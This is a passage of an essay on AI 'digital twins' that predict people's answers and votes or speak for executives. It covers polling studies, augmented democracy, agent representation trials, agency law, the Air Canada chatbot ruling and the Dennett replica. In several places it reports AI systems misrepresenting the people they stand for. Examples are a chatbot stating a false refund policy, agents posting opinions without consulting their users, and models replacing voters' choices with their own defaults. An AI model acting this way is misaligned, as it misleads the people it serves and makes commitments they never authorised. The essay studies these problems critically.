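Even the shopping result may depend less on the individual than it appears to. Deng and colleagues also trained a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a short series of splits, on the same 20 people's purchases. Using product details and the seven personal answers, it scored 65.8%, better than the twin. Its predictions did not change when the researchers shuffled the personal answers among participants, because it had learned only which products people tend to buy. A second tree, which used summary scores for spending and brand preference, reached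 68.5%. It lost about three points when they shuffled those scores, so only about three points of its accuracy clearly depended on who the person was.

### Twins of unusual people

A person's twin adds something to a poll only when that person would answer differently from most people. These are also the cases in which the person has most to lose if others rely on the twin, and the results so far suggest that twins are least reliable in these cases.

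Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for people with common patterns of answers and lowest for those with rare ones. Zhang and Ma found that on every Twin-2K-500 task, the twins' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because any cautious forecast stays near the average and is therefore most wrong about people far from it. People's own extreme answers also tend to move closer to the average when researchers ask again, because some of them were flukes.

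The effect is still large. Ahn and colleagues' figures imply that if a person's answer is 10 points from the average on a 100-point scale, her answer when asked again will be about 6 points from it, on average, while her twin's will be only 1 or 2 points from it. The twin therefore loses most of what is unusual about her, including most of what she would repeat.

People risk having an inaccurate twin when they differ from what the model would predict by default, which is not always the same as being far from the average. Di Cursi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 estimated personality from people's Facebook posts, its error for openness was about 1.1 points on a five-point scale for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half, and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Openness was generally high in this group, and the model probably rates people as fairly open by default. An extreme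 person can therefore have an accurate twin if the model's default lies in the same direction.

A twin can also be accurate for an unusual person if the data show what is unusual about her. Zhang and Ma found that the pull towards the average was weakest when the twins had the full record or the answers most relevant to personality. Someone who has written for years against all military spending will probably have a twin that opposes a new fighter jet, even if few people share her view. A twin is more likely to be wrong about someone who holds an unexpected view she has never mentioned, such as a lifelong party loyalist who disagrees with her party on one issue.

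A reader who sees only the twin's answer cannot tell these cases apart. A conventional answer from the twin is weak evidence that its original agrees, because the twin would probably have given the same answer even if she disagreed. Developers could measure this by scoring a twin separately on questions where its original disagreed with the majority. The twin that always says yes has a normalised accuracy of 0.89 but would score zero on those questions.

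## Casting a citizen's vote by prediction

A person loses very little when a poll uses a simulation that gets her answer wrong, but the mistake matters more if the simulation's answer counts as her vote. In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed that citizens could have personal software agents that predict how they would vote on each bill before parliament. He calls the idea augmented democracy.

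Hidalgo wants to solve a shortage of attention, as he explains in *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to common questions about the talk. Madrid has let residents decide how to spend €30 million of public money, but only a few proposals there received more than a few dozen votes. A citizen who spent 20 minutes on each of 300 bills a year would need 100 hours.

In Hidalgo's design, a citizen volunteers some data, such as questionnaire answers or her reading habits, and picks a prediction program from an open market. The program combines her data with information about a bill to predict her vote, and she corrects it when it is wrong. Hidalgo wants the first systems to be unofficial. Each prediction would be visible only to its owner, and the totals would not be binding. Used this way, a prediction is only evidence of what she thinks. But Hidalgo also describes a dial that would let a society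 delegate anywhere from one decision in a million to most of its decisions to these programs. At some point on that dial, the prediction replaces her vote.

### The Brazilian test

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the prediction step in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies, or about 33 per volunteer. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model, Meta's Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time and the next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

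The models outperformed a simple rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that left-wing volunteers always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's, so it cannot predict choices between two policies of the same candidate. The models predicted those choices with 65% to 77% accuracy.

These were not yet the personal agents Hidalgo had described, because the prompt for a volunteer in the test half gave facts such as age, sex, education, political leaning and home city, but none of the person's own choices. Two volunteers with the same profile would have received identical predicted votes. Predictions were more accurate for liberals and for college-educated people, and sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

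The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, poorly estimated each policy's popularity among all 267, with a fit of about 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the group raised the fit to about 0.75. All six models are now old, and newer ones might do better on both tasks.

### Counting predicted votes

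Suppose 1,000 people would vote 520 to 480 for a bill, and their simulations vote in their place. If the simulations get 10% of each side wrong, they turn 52 yes votes into no and 48 no votes into yes. The bill still passes, by 516 to 484, although 100 people's votes are wrong.

Now suppose the twins are more accurate overall but mispredict 12% of yes voters and 4% of no voters. About 62 yes votes become no, and about 19 no votes become yes. The twins get only about 82 people wrong, but the bill fails by about 477 to 523.

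The result depends on how far the errors on one side outnumber those on the other. The bill fails if the yes votes wrongly cast as no outnumber the no votes wrongly cast as yes by more than 20, which is half the majority. The difference was 4 in the first count and about 43 in the second. A developer who reports only that the twins are "92% accurate" leaves out this difference, which decides the outcome.

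Random errors can also reverse the result of a small vote. If each twin independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the bill fails about one time in 25. If the chance is 30%, roughly GPT-3.5's error rate in the Brazilian test, the bill fails more than a quarter of the time. In an electorate of millions, random errors like these almost cancel out, but errors that mostly favor one side do not.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found that language models made lopsided errors when predicting real votes. They gave the models the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of Americans who had told a national survey how they voted for president. For the 2020 election, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 84.8% of 5,141 votes correctly and got roughly 780 wrong. Most of these errors cancelled out, but the predicted Democratic share was still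 3.1 points too low. That cuts the Democratic lead by 6.2 points, more than the 4.5 points by which Joe Biden won the popular vote that year.

Claude's predictions put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. Repeating the question didn't help, because the model gave the same vote five times out of five for more than 99% of people. *Generative AI voting* (2026) had argued that fair methods of collective choice can withstand the biases and inconsistencies of language models. Qi and colleagues accept that combining votes cancels out random mistakes, but show it preserves mistakes a model makes about a whole group.

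Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, while leaving out race increased its average error across racial groups by 42%. Neither change significantly reduced accuracy. Someone therefore has to choose which facts about voters to give the model, and that choice could decide a close election.

### Trials with people who could speak for themselves

More recent trials have let people see what an agent does in their name. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person did this in three ways, on different topics. In one, they joined a written discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took part on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed them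 and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent took part for them and 6.1 when the single model wrote the budget.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and how accurate they thought it was explained virtually none of their preference for speaking in person. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". This suggests that people want to take part as well as have their views counted. The evidence is not conclusive, since participants may have just enjoyed the live discussion more, and they rated the two processes about equally fair.

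Agents can also give people unequal influence. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less moved the group's budget closer to what the person they represented wanted. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on models from four other companies. Two citizens with equally accurate agents could therefore have an unequal say if one chose a more persuasive model.

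The usual safeguard is to let people correct their agents. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents represent their users continuously. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later joins discussions without telling the user first, where it writes an opinion and ranks the group's proposed statements. The user can change any of this at any time, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one.

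The other 83 may have been satisfied, but more likely many of them never looked. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. The site also has no way to distinguish corrections of an agent's mistake from corrections made because the user changed her mind.

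### If the prediction were perfect

Better models will probably remove many of these errors. If a twin could always correctly predict how its original, Ana, would vote, would anyone still need to ask her?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that the sentence "I am going to fail this exam" can be a prediction or a statement of intention. A student who has not studied is making a prediction, and supports it with evidence, such as her earlier marks. A student who means to fail, perhaps to annoy her parents, supports it with her reasons for wanting to fail. Evidence that she will fail is irrelevant, because she is telling us what she has decided to do.

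Anscombe also imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake that changing the list would not fix. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the detective's notes are wrong. A twin is like a detective who writes the notes in advance. If it predicts that Ana will vote yes and she votes no, the prediction is wrong, and nobody would ask her to correct her ballot. A perfect twin's predictions never need correcting, but they are accurate only because they match what Ana would do.

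Another possible defense of asking Ana is that she knows her own mind best. In his 1984 essay "First Person Authority", the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we presume people are right about their own beliefs because a speaker generally knows what she means by her words, while listeners have to interpret them. If a speaker knows that she holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" to be true, and knows what she means by it, she knows what she believes.

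But Davidson's presumption can fail in a particular case. Ana might sincerely tell a pollster that she will vote yes while her perfect twin correctly predicts that she will vote no. His account is a good reason to believe her over any twin that exists today, but it does not explain why a perfect twin could not replace her.

Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) offers a better explanation. If you ask Ana whether she thinks the town should build a bypass, she normally thinks about traffic, cost and the fields it would cross, rather than looking for evidence about herself. By answering, she makes up her mind, and others can then ask her to defend the answer. Moran calls this kind of statement an avowal. He contrasts it with the case of a patient whose therapist convinces her, on good evidence, that she believes someone betrayed her. When she considers whether that person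 did betray her, she may still be unable to say yes. She has learned about her belief much as she might learn about someone else's.

Ana would be in a similar position if she read her twin's prediction. She would learn how she was going to vote, but she would still have to decide whether the bypass was worth the money. If she simply accepted the prediction, she would not have considered the question on the ballot. The prediction would also leave her free to change her mind until she cast her vote.

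Moran's point about answering for one's view fits a show of hands better than a secret ballot, where nobody can demand a voter's reasons. Even so, Ana can later regret a secret vote or be proud of it, because she cast it. If the twin had voted without her involvement, she could say at most that it voted as she would have.

It is also unclear which vote a perfect twin should predict. Ana might vote yes today, no after a week of debate, and yes again after reading the costings. The twin could forecast all three votes correctly, but somebody would have to choose which one to count. Normally Ana makes this choice herself, by deciding when she has heard enough. Changes of mind like hers are common. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who joined the discussion moved an average of 15.4% of their own proposed budget from one priority to another.

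Ana could still appoint the twin. Britain already lets voters appoint another person as a proxy, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives for company votes, where proxies are routine. The twin's authority would come from the appointment, as a lawyer's authority to settle a dispute does. A perfect record of predictions would be a good reason for Ana to appoint the twin, but it would not authorize the twin to vote for her unless she did.

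### Whether it matters that she would have agreed

A defender of predicted voting might reply that Ana would have appointed the twin if anyone had asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this form in a 1973 essay on John Rawls, who had based principles of justice on what people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Even if he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, nobody would have the right to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

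Dworkin thought that a hypothetical agreement could still draw attention to a separate good reason for doing something. If poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, one of them may say that everyone would have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. That hypothetical agreement doesn't bind them, but the remark is persuasive because abandoning the hand is obviously fair. Similarly, if Ana would have agreed to let a twin vote for her, that may show that the arrangement is sensible, but she has not agreed to it.

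David Enoch replied in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) that what someone would have agreed to can matter in its own right. He divides autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation, which is living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Only actual consent can respect a person's sovereignty, but acting as she would have wanted can protect her from a life at odds with her values, even if nobody asked her.

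Enoch's distinction explains why predictions seem more acceptable in some public decisions than in others. If a flood closes a road and the council must choose a diversion within the hour, a good prediction of what residents would want is a reason to choose one route over another. An election is different because its purpose is to give each citizen an equal share of the final say, and predicting how Ana would have voted does not give her that share. This argument is harder to make when a person cannot be asked at all, as with an unconscious patient.

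### The case for not asking

People sometimes misjudge what they will want. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even if they would probably be full when the snack arrived. A program with a long record of a person's choices might well predict next week's preference better than that person can.

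The same weakness makes standing instructions to a twin risky. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in 2013 that people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older said they had changed over the past decade. Someone who appoints a twin today will probably underestimate how soon it will become outdated. Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving recorded preferences an expiry date, which would partly solve this problem.

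If people misjudge their own interests, a developer might want the twin to vote for what is good for them in the long run. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 100 invented voters and several models that are now old. Support for limiting carbon emissions was 75% when the models predicted the voters' choices and nearly 100% when they judged the voters' long-term interests. Most experts also support limiting emissions. But support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%, close to the models' own default answer, even though experts have no such consensus on it. Ana can check a prediction of her vote by voting, but she has no comparable way to check a program's judgment of what is good for her, so errors in that judgment would be harder to catch.

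Asking people also takes their time, and those with the least time are probably the first to drop out. A vote that attracts a few dozen residents may reflect a city's wishes less well than decent predictions would. The Brazilian results support this, since the models most improved the estimate of people's wishes when the sample was smallest.

Other people already make many choices for us by default. British employers enrol most of their workers in a pension without asking, and a worker who opts out within a month gets her contributions back. Fund managers vote on company resolutions with shares they hold for millions of savers. Few people object, partly because nobody claims that the worker chose the pension or that the savers voted.

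A prediction could reasonably replace asking people when the decision is small and easy to reverse, they know this is being done, and someone has checked the twins' errors on each side of similar questions. For example, a housing association might use twins to choose the opening hours of a shared laundry and change them if residents complain. Predictions could also inform larger decisions, but only as advice.

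If the twin's answer will count as Ana's vote, she should have appointed the twin and be able to override its answer before the count. The low number of corrections on Habermolt suggests that if Ana doesn't override an answer, that is poor evidence that she agrees with it. For anything important, it would be safer for the twin to suggest a vote and for Ana to cast it.

Even then she might approve whatever it suggests. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026), who led the Brazilian test, warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens trust their twins so much that they care less about understanding what they are voting for. They could still override their twins, but would no longer know when to. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that citizens should control the models and data behind their twins, and does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI.

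A council can use predictions without overstating them by publishing them separately from the votes. It could report that 300 residents voted on the bypass and that the twins of 5,000 others predict a split of about 55 to 45, along with the twins' past errors on local questions. Councillors could then decide how much weight to give the prediction. Adding the predictions to the votes would count 5,000 people as having voted when they had not.

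## A chief executive's and a philosopher's authorised doubles

Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a constant value against the dollar. He used Anthropic's Claude to build an AI twin of himself from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. At first he used it to help him write, and he liked how well it captured his thinking. In 2026 he let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026) quotes him as saying that employees can talk to it before they bring something to him, and that it is there for anyone at Circle "who wants to have a dialogue with me".

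Employees can try out a proposal on the twin before taking it to Allaire, or they can talk to the twin instead of him. In the first case, the twin provides a forecast of his reaction, which his real reaction soon replaces. In the second, an employee may believe that she knows what the chief executive wants, and act on it. Allaire seems to have approved both uses, so he has authorised the twin to speak for him, unlike the Americans whom Park and colleagues simulated.

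It is less clear what he appointed it to say. The Star's account mentions no forbidden topics, no power to approve spending or hiring, and no procedure for correcting a wrong answer. Sewards began with similarly loose limits but later restricted AI Mark to set phrases.

Some executives' twins have had narrower tasks. In April 2026 Sam Sidhu, the head of Customers Bank, had his twin deliver his prepared remarks on a call with financial analysts. He told the analysts 30 minutes in, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Fortune*. They might reasonably have wanted to know sooner, but the twin generated none of the words, so Sidhu is as answerable for them as if he had read them out. At Uber, some teams built a "Dara AI" so they could rehearse their presentations to the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026) reports that he learned of it from a member of his team. A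 team that gets a favourable response from Dara AI still has to persuade Khosrowshahi himself.

### What a twin can commit a company to

Suppose a Circle employee asks the twin whether she may work from Lisbon next year. It says yes, she gives up her flat, and the personnel department then refuses. If Allaire's human chief of staff had said yes, agency law would determine whether Circle had to honour it. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law written by judges, lawyers and academics. Under its definition, given in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent accepts.

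The chief of staff has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what Allaire has said or done, that he wants her to approve such moves. If he told her last week to send all these requests to the personnel department, she has none.

Circle may still have to keep the chief of staff's promise under apparent authority. The employee must reasonably believe that the chief of staff had the power to make it, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", in the wording reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. If Allaire once announced that his chief of staff decides who works where, a private instruction to her doesn't protect Circle. Her own assurance that she has the power is not enough, because it didn't come from him. Even without an announcement, Circle may be liable under estoppel if it carelessly let the employee believe in the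 approval and the employee gave up her flat because of it.

Allaire could also ratify the promise afterwards, by saying so or by acting in a way that makes sense only if he accepts it. The law then treats the promise as if the chief of staff had been entitled to make it all along. To ratify it, Allaire must know the important facts and accept the whole bargain. Silence sometimes counts as acceptance, so an executive who reads every transcript, as Sewards did, and lets a promise stand may be in a weaker position than one who never looks. With more than 1,000 employees asking questions, Allaire will never hear about most of what his twin says, so he can't ratify it.

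A chief executive is also an agent, and Allaire's principal is Circle, whose board chose him for his judgement. An agent generally needs the principal's permission to delegate work that depends on that judgement. Allaire can let a twin air his opinions without asking anyone, but if he wants the twin to make decisions that belong to his office, the board should have a say.

These rules don't apply directly to the twin, because an agent has to be a person. A program can't agree to act for anyone, owes nobody loyalty, and has no money to compensate a principal it has let down. It is also hard to see how it could have the reasonable belief about Allaire's wishes that actual authority requires. The Restatement's commentary therefore classes a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state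 has adopted, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no human has looked at the terms.

If the twin is a tool, Circle can't blame it for disobeying instructions, as it might blame an employee. The dispute over Lisbon would depend on what Circle had led its staff to believe. If every conversation began with a notice that the twin cannot approve anything, an employee who gave up her flat relying on its answer would have a weak case. Her case would be stronger if she had heard only that talking to the twin was a dialogue with Allaire. A label like the one on messages from Microsoft's office twin would not be enough to avoid accidental promises. The company also has to tell people what the twin may promise.

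*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have good ways to think about making software do what its user wants and no more, but have neglected loyalty and the people who deal with the software. At Circle, the people who deal with the software are the employees.

In law, a company also generally counts as having received a message given to an agent appointed to receive such messages. Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that David Sandström, marketing chief at the payments company Klarna, told colleagues to ring his AI clone with their complaints because he "didn't want to hear the whining" in meetings. If one of those calls were about harassment, Klarna would probably struggle to argue that nobody had informed it, because one of its executives had told staff to use that number.

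### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site said that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page explaining that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt flew at full price, applied for the refund, and took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal when it refused.

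Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

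Air Canada had to pay even though no one there had approved the statement and it contradicted the airline's written policy. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate and a customer had lost money by relying on it. Rivers did not have to find that the chatbot had made a binding offer. This matters for twins because a company can owe compensation for what its software said without having agreed to it or believed it. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary, so a company would be unwise to count on a different result.

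Circle's employee could make a similar argument about Lisbon. She would have to show that relying on the twin was reasonable, which is harder for someone who could have emailed the personnel department than for a customer buying a ticket. In her favour, the twin carries the chief executive's name, whereas Air Canada's chatbot did not represent any particular person.

### Dennett's answer among four imitations

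An accurate twin would make fewer such promises. The best-known test of whether a twin can pass for its original involved the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote for half a century about consciousness, free will and religion and died in 2024. With his permission, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of his published work. They described the test in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2024).

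The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, such as whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. They then collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking out the good ones. Judges saw all five answers in random order and tried to find Dennett's, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The ordinary participants, recruited online, answered five questions instead of ten and looked for the answer by a human philosopher.

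| Judges | Number | Average correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers had expected the experts to get about eight in ten right. If an expert recognises Dennett's answer on some share of the questions, *k*, and guesses on the rest, then *k* + 0.2 × (1 − *k*) = 0.51, which makes *k* about 0.39. The experts would then have recognised about four answers in ten. The same calculation gives one in twenty for ordinary participants.

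GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current model would very likely fool the experts more often. But the questions suited the method, because Dennett had published at length on most of these subjects. The studies of Twin-2K-500 found that twins do best when the record contains something close to the new question. The test would have been harder if the questions had covered subjects Dennett had never discussed in print.

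### Whether a convincing answer is a view he held

The experiment's design gives a reason for doubt, because the model gave four answers to each question and nothing prevented them from contradicting each other. If one answer says that a robot could have beliefs and another says it could not, each might fool some of the experts, but Dennett can't have held both views. Whether experts mistake an answer for his depends on its style, its vocabulary and how well it fits what they remember of his books, and an answer that misstates his views can do well on all of these.

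In his 1978 essay "How to Change Your Mind", Dennett himself distinguished beliefs from opinions. Beliefs in his sense show up in what a creature does and expects, so a dog can have them. An opinion is a sentence that a person has accepted as true, which is rather like betting on it. We might learn from a good model of Dennett what he believed on a subject he never wrote about, since a belief of that kind can exist before anyone puts it into words. But he would have no opinion in his sense until he had considered the sentence and accepted it. Moran's account of avowal supports much the same conclusion.

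Dennett told the magazine *Vice* in 2022 that most of the model's answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense, and that he would happily sign on to some of the best. He came close to ratifying those, but he didn't say which ones he meant, so a reader who finds a plausible answer still can't cite it as his. If he had endorsed a particular answer, it would have become his opinion, even though the model wrote it.

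In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) report an agreement that no third party would have access to the model that imitated Daniel Dennett, and that it would not outlive him. The team deleted it after his death. In 2023 Dennett had argued in *The Atlantic* for a ban on "counterfeit people", his name for AI systems that pass as human. He consented to an experiment on how well a machine could imitate him, but this did not authorise the model to answer for him, even on the questions where it fooled half the experts.

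Allaire's position is almost the reverse. He gave his twin a public role, but the evidence for its accuracy is that he was impressed. He is a good judge of whether an answer he reads is right, but he will see few of the answers his employees get. He also first judged the twin as a writing assistant, when he could correct every draft. Its sources may also make it less accurate, because podcast interviews and public writing record what a chief executive is willing to say to outsiders, including competitors. SHRM, an American association for human-resources managers, warns that a leader's digital proxy may become a "curated, sanitized version" of what the leader intends.

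In the closest test with a chief executive, Choudhury (2024) and two colleagues trained a model on an executive's past communications and asked employees to tell its responses from his. The employees correctly identified the AI's responses 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance. So employees may not notice when a twin is writing, which is a reason to label what it writes. Like the Dennett experiment, though, the test doesn't show whether the person being simulated would have given the same answers.

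Circle could test the twin against Allaire without much effort. Allaire could answer 100 questions that employees had already asked the twin, before seeing its replies. Colleagues who didn't know which answers were his could then judge whether each pair would lead an employee to do the same thing. The most informative questions would be those on which Allaire disagrees with most technology executives.

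### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions

A person may be entitled to make a twin whether or not it speaks for anyone. In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions that together make it permissible to create and use what they call a digital duplicate. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) compares these conditions to a safety net, since they rule out the worst abuses without recommending anything.

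The first condition is informed consent, both to making the duplicate and to its continued use. The person must know who is copying them and why, be able to try the duplicate before others do, and remain free to withdraw. The duplicate must also have some value that other people can recognise, so a fraudster's pleasure in what he has stolen doesn't count. Those who deal with it must know that it is a duplicate, and somebody must take suitable steps to reduce the risks. Finally, the occasion must not call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a husband or wife who fails this condition by sending a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening after work.

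Danaher and Nyholm think the model of Dennett passes. He consented, the research was interesting, the judges knew that most of the answers came from a machine, and nobody needed him to be there in person. The agreement to delete the model also addressed their biggest worry, that digital files are easy to copy and hard to get back.

Allaire's twin does less well. He clearly consented, but internal messages tend to include other people's words, and his colleagues may not have expected theirs to end up in a chatbot. Employees who open the twin know what they are talking to, but someone who receives its answer in an email that begins "Jeremy thinks" may not. Reducing this risk would require at least a list of things the twin may not decide and a quick way for Allaire to send a correction to everyone who received a wrong answer.

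Allaire may not need to answer a question about company strategy himself, but an employee who is about to lose her job can fairly expect a human being. People also insist on the real person in less painful cases. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings, but The Star quotes him as saying, "They actually want to meet me." Students at the school do, however, practise business pitches on avatars of their professors, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). As at Uber, people seem to accept a double for rehearsal but not as a replacement.

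Fenwick and Jurcys argue that the law should let a person own any twin of themselves, even one that a company built, and control its use, transfer and deletion. This would matter if Allaire left Circle. He could withdraw his consent, but the company would presumably still own the internal messages. The Straits Times mentions a start-up, Sensay, that plans to make AI versions of departing employees so that companies can keep consulting them. A former chief executive whose twin kept advising the staff would be in an odd position, particularly if he had joined a competitor.

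None of the five conditions directly requires a duplicate to be accurate. Danaher and Nyholm count misrepresentation among the harms to reduce, so a twin could meet every condition and still often give answers its original would reject. Their principle can therefore justify Allaire in offering his twin to employees, but employees need another reason to treat what it says as his view.

### What a replica can continue

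Karpus and Strasser look for such a reason in the link between a person and a replica. Strasser also helped build the Dennett model. They start from Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, beliefs, desires and other traits that carry over from one time to another. Connectedness comes in degrees. A woman has more of these connections to herself last week than to herself at the age of six.

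Karpus and Strasser then imagine a "zombie" replica, which has no conscious experience but whose answers depend causally on what the original person believed and wanted. If connectedness requires consciousness, nothing of the person continues in such a replica. If it doesn't, the replica may carry what they call a sliver of the person, meaning some of what made her who she was but not enough to count as her survival. They leave open whether connectedness requires consciousness.

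Karpus and Strasser think a replica can pass on a small part of a person even on the stricter view. A reader who sincerely takes up Parfit's ideas from his book has a belief that came from Parfit, and a chatbot could have the same effect. They admit that this may sound absurd, since it seems to imply that parts of Jesus live on in Christians. They suggest either requiring that a person be able to form beliefs independently, or accepting the conclusion while remembering how small these parts are.

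They also point out that readers of a book interpret words the author chose, while a chatbot chooses new words and so does part of the interpreting before the reader sees anything.

This difference is more useful for judging the two twins than the question of survival. Suppose Allaire's twin tells an engineer that the company should put security ahead of speed, and she adopts the principle. If the twin got it from his messages, she has learned something from him. But if Claude supplied it because most financial companies favour security, she wrongly attributes it to him. She can't tell which happened from the answer alone, but she could check if the twin showed her the message it relied on. The Dennett model couldn't do this, because fine-tuning had blended his books with everything else the model had learned.

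Karpus and Strasser recommend that replicas disclose how strongly they are connected to their originals, but concede that this will be hard to measure. It would be easier to publish a rate of agreement, as Park and colleagues do.

Their view of responsibility is less convincing. They argue that if a replica extends a person, the person has some claim to what it produces and must accept responsibility for the effects, at least if the person consented to it. They notice that a very faithful replica might make its original partly responsible even without consent. They call this "rather repugnant" and leave the matter open.

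The problem disappears if responsibility comes from deploying a system, as it did in the Air Canada case. That chatbot wasn't given any person's memories or beliefs, and the airline still had to pay for its mistake. On the same basis, Circle should be responsible for what its twin tells employees, even when Allaire would never have said it.

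## Earlier wishes and present wishes in dementia

If Jeremy Allaire disagrees with his twin, his employees will take his word over the twin's. Dementia makes it harder to know whose word to take. Someone may write down what she wants to happen if she loses her memory, then seem to want something else once she has lost it. Writers on the subject call the person who stated the earlier wish the then-self, and the same person later the now-self. A twin built from the old letters and emails of a woman with dementia would imitate her then-self while her now-self was still alive.

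Until now, people have mostly recorded their wishes in advance directives, the instructions they give while competent about their treatment after they lose the capacity to decide. Philosophers have argued for forty years about when a directive should prevail over what the patient wants now, and much of that argument also applies to simulations of the patient.

### Margo and Mrs Cornel

As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known (quoted in Carter 2022, *Advance Directives*). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia.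 If she then caught pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

The other patient, whom Wijsbek and Nys (2022) call Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, did leave a directive. She was a retired Dutch teacher whose mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, she signed a request for euthanasia. She wanted it when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still to some degree competent, and she did not want to enter a nursing home for people with dementia. In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I myself think the time is ripe". Wijsbek and Nys attribute the change to her geriatrician, who had told her that the Dutch medical association expected patients to confirm such a request before a doctor acted on it.

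Mrs Cornel moved into a nursing home in March 2016. She wandered the corridors at night looking for her husband, cried a great deal, and told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But several times, when the subject of dying came up, she answered, "Not now though, it's not that bad yet," according to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *KEY POINTS*, the official finding on the case. The home's doctor, Marinou Arends, asked her three times whether she should help her die, but Mrs Cornel never said yes.

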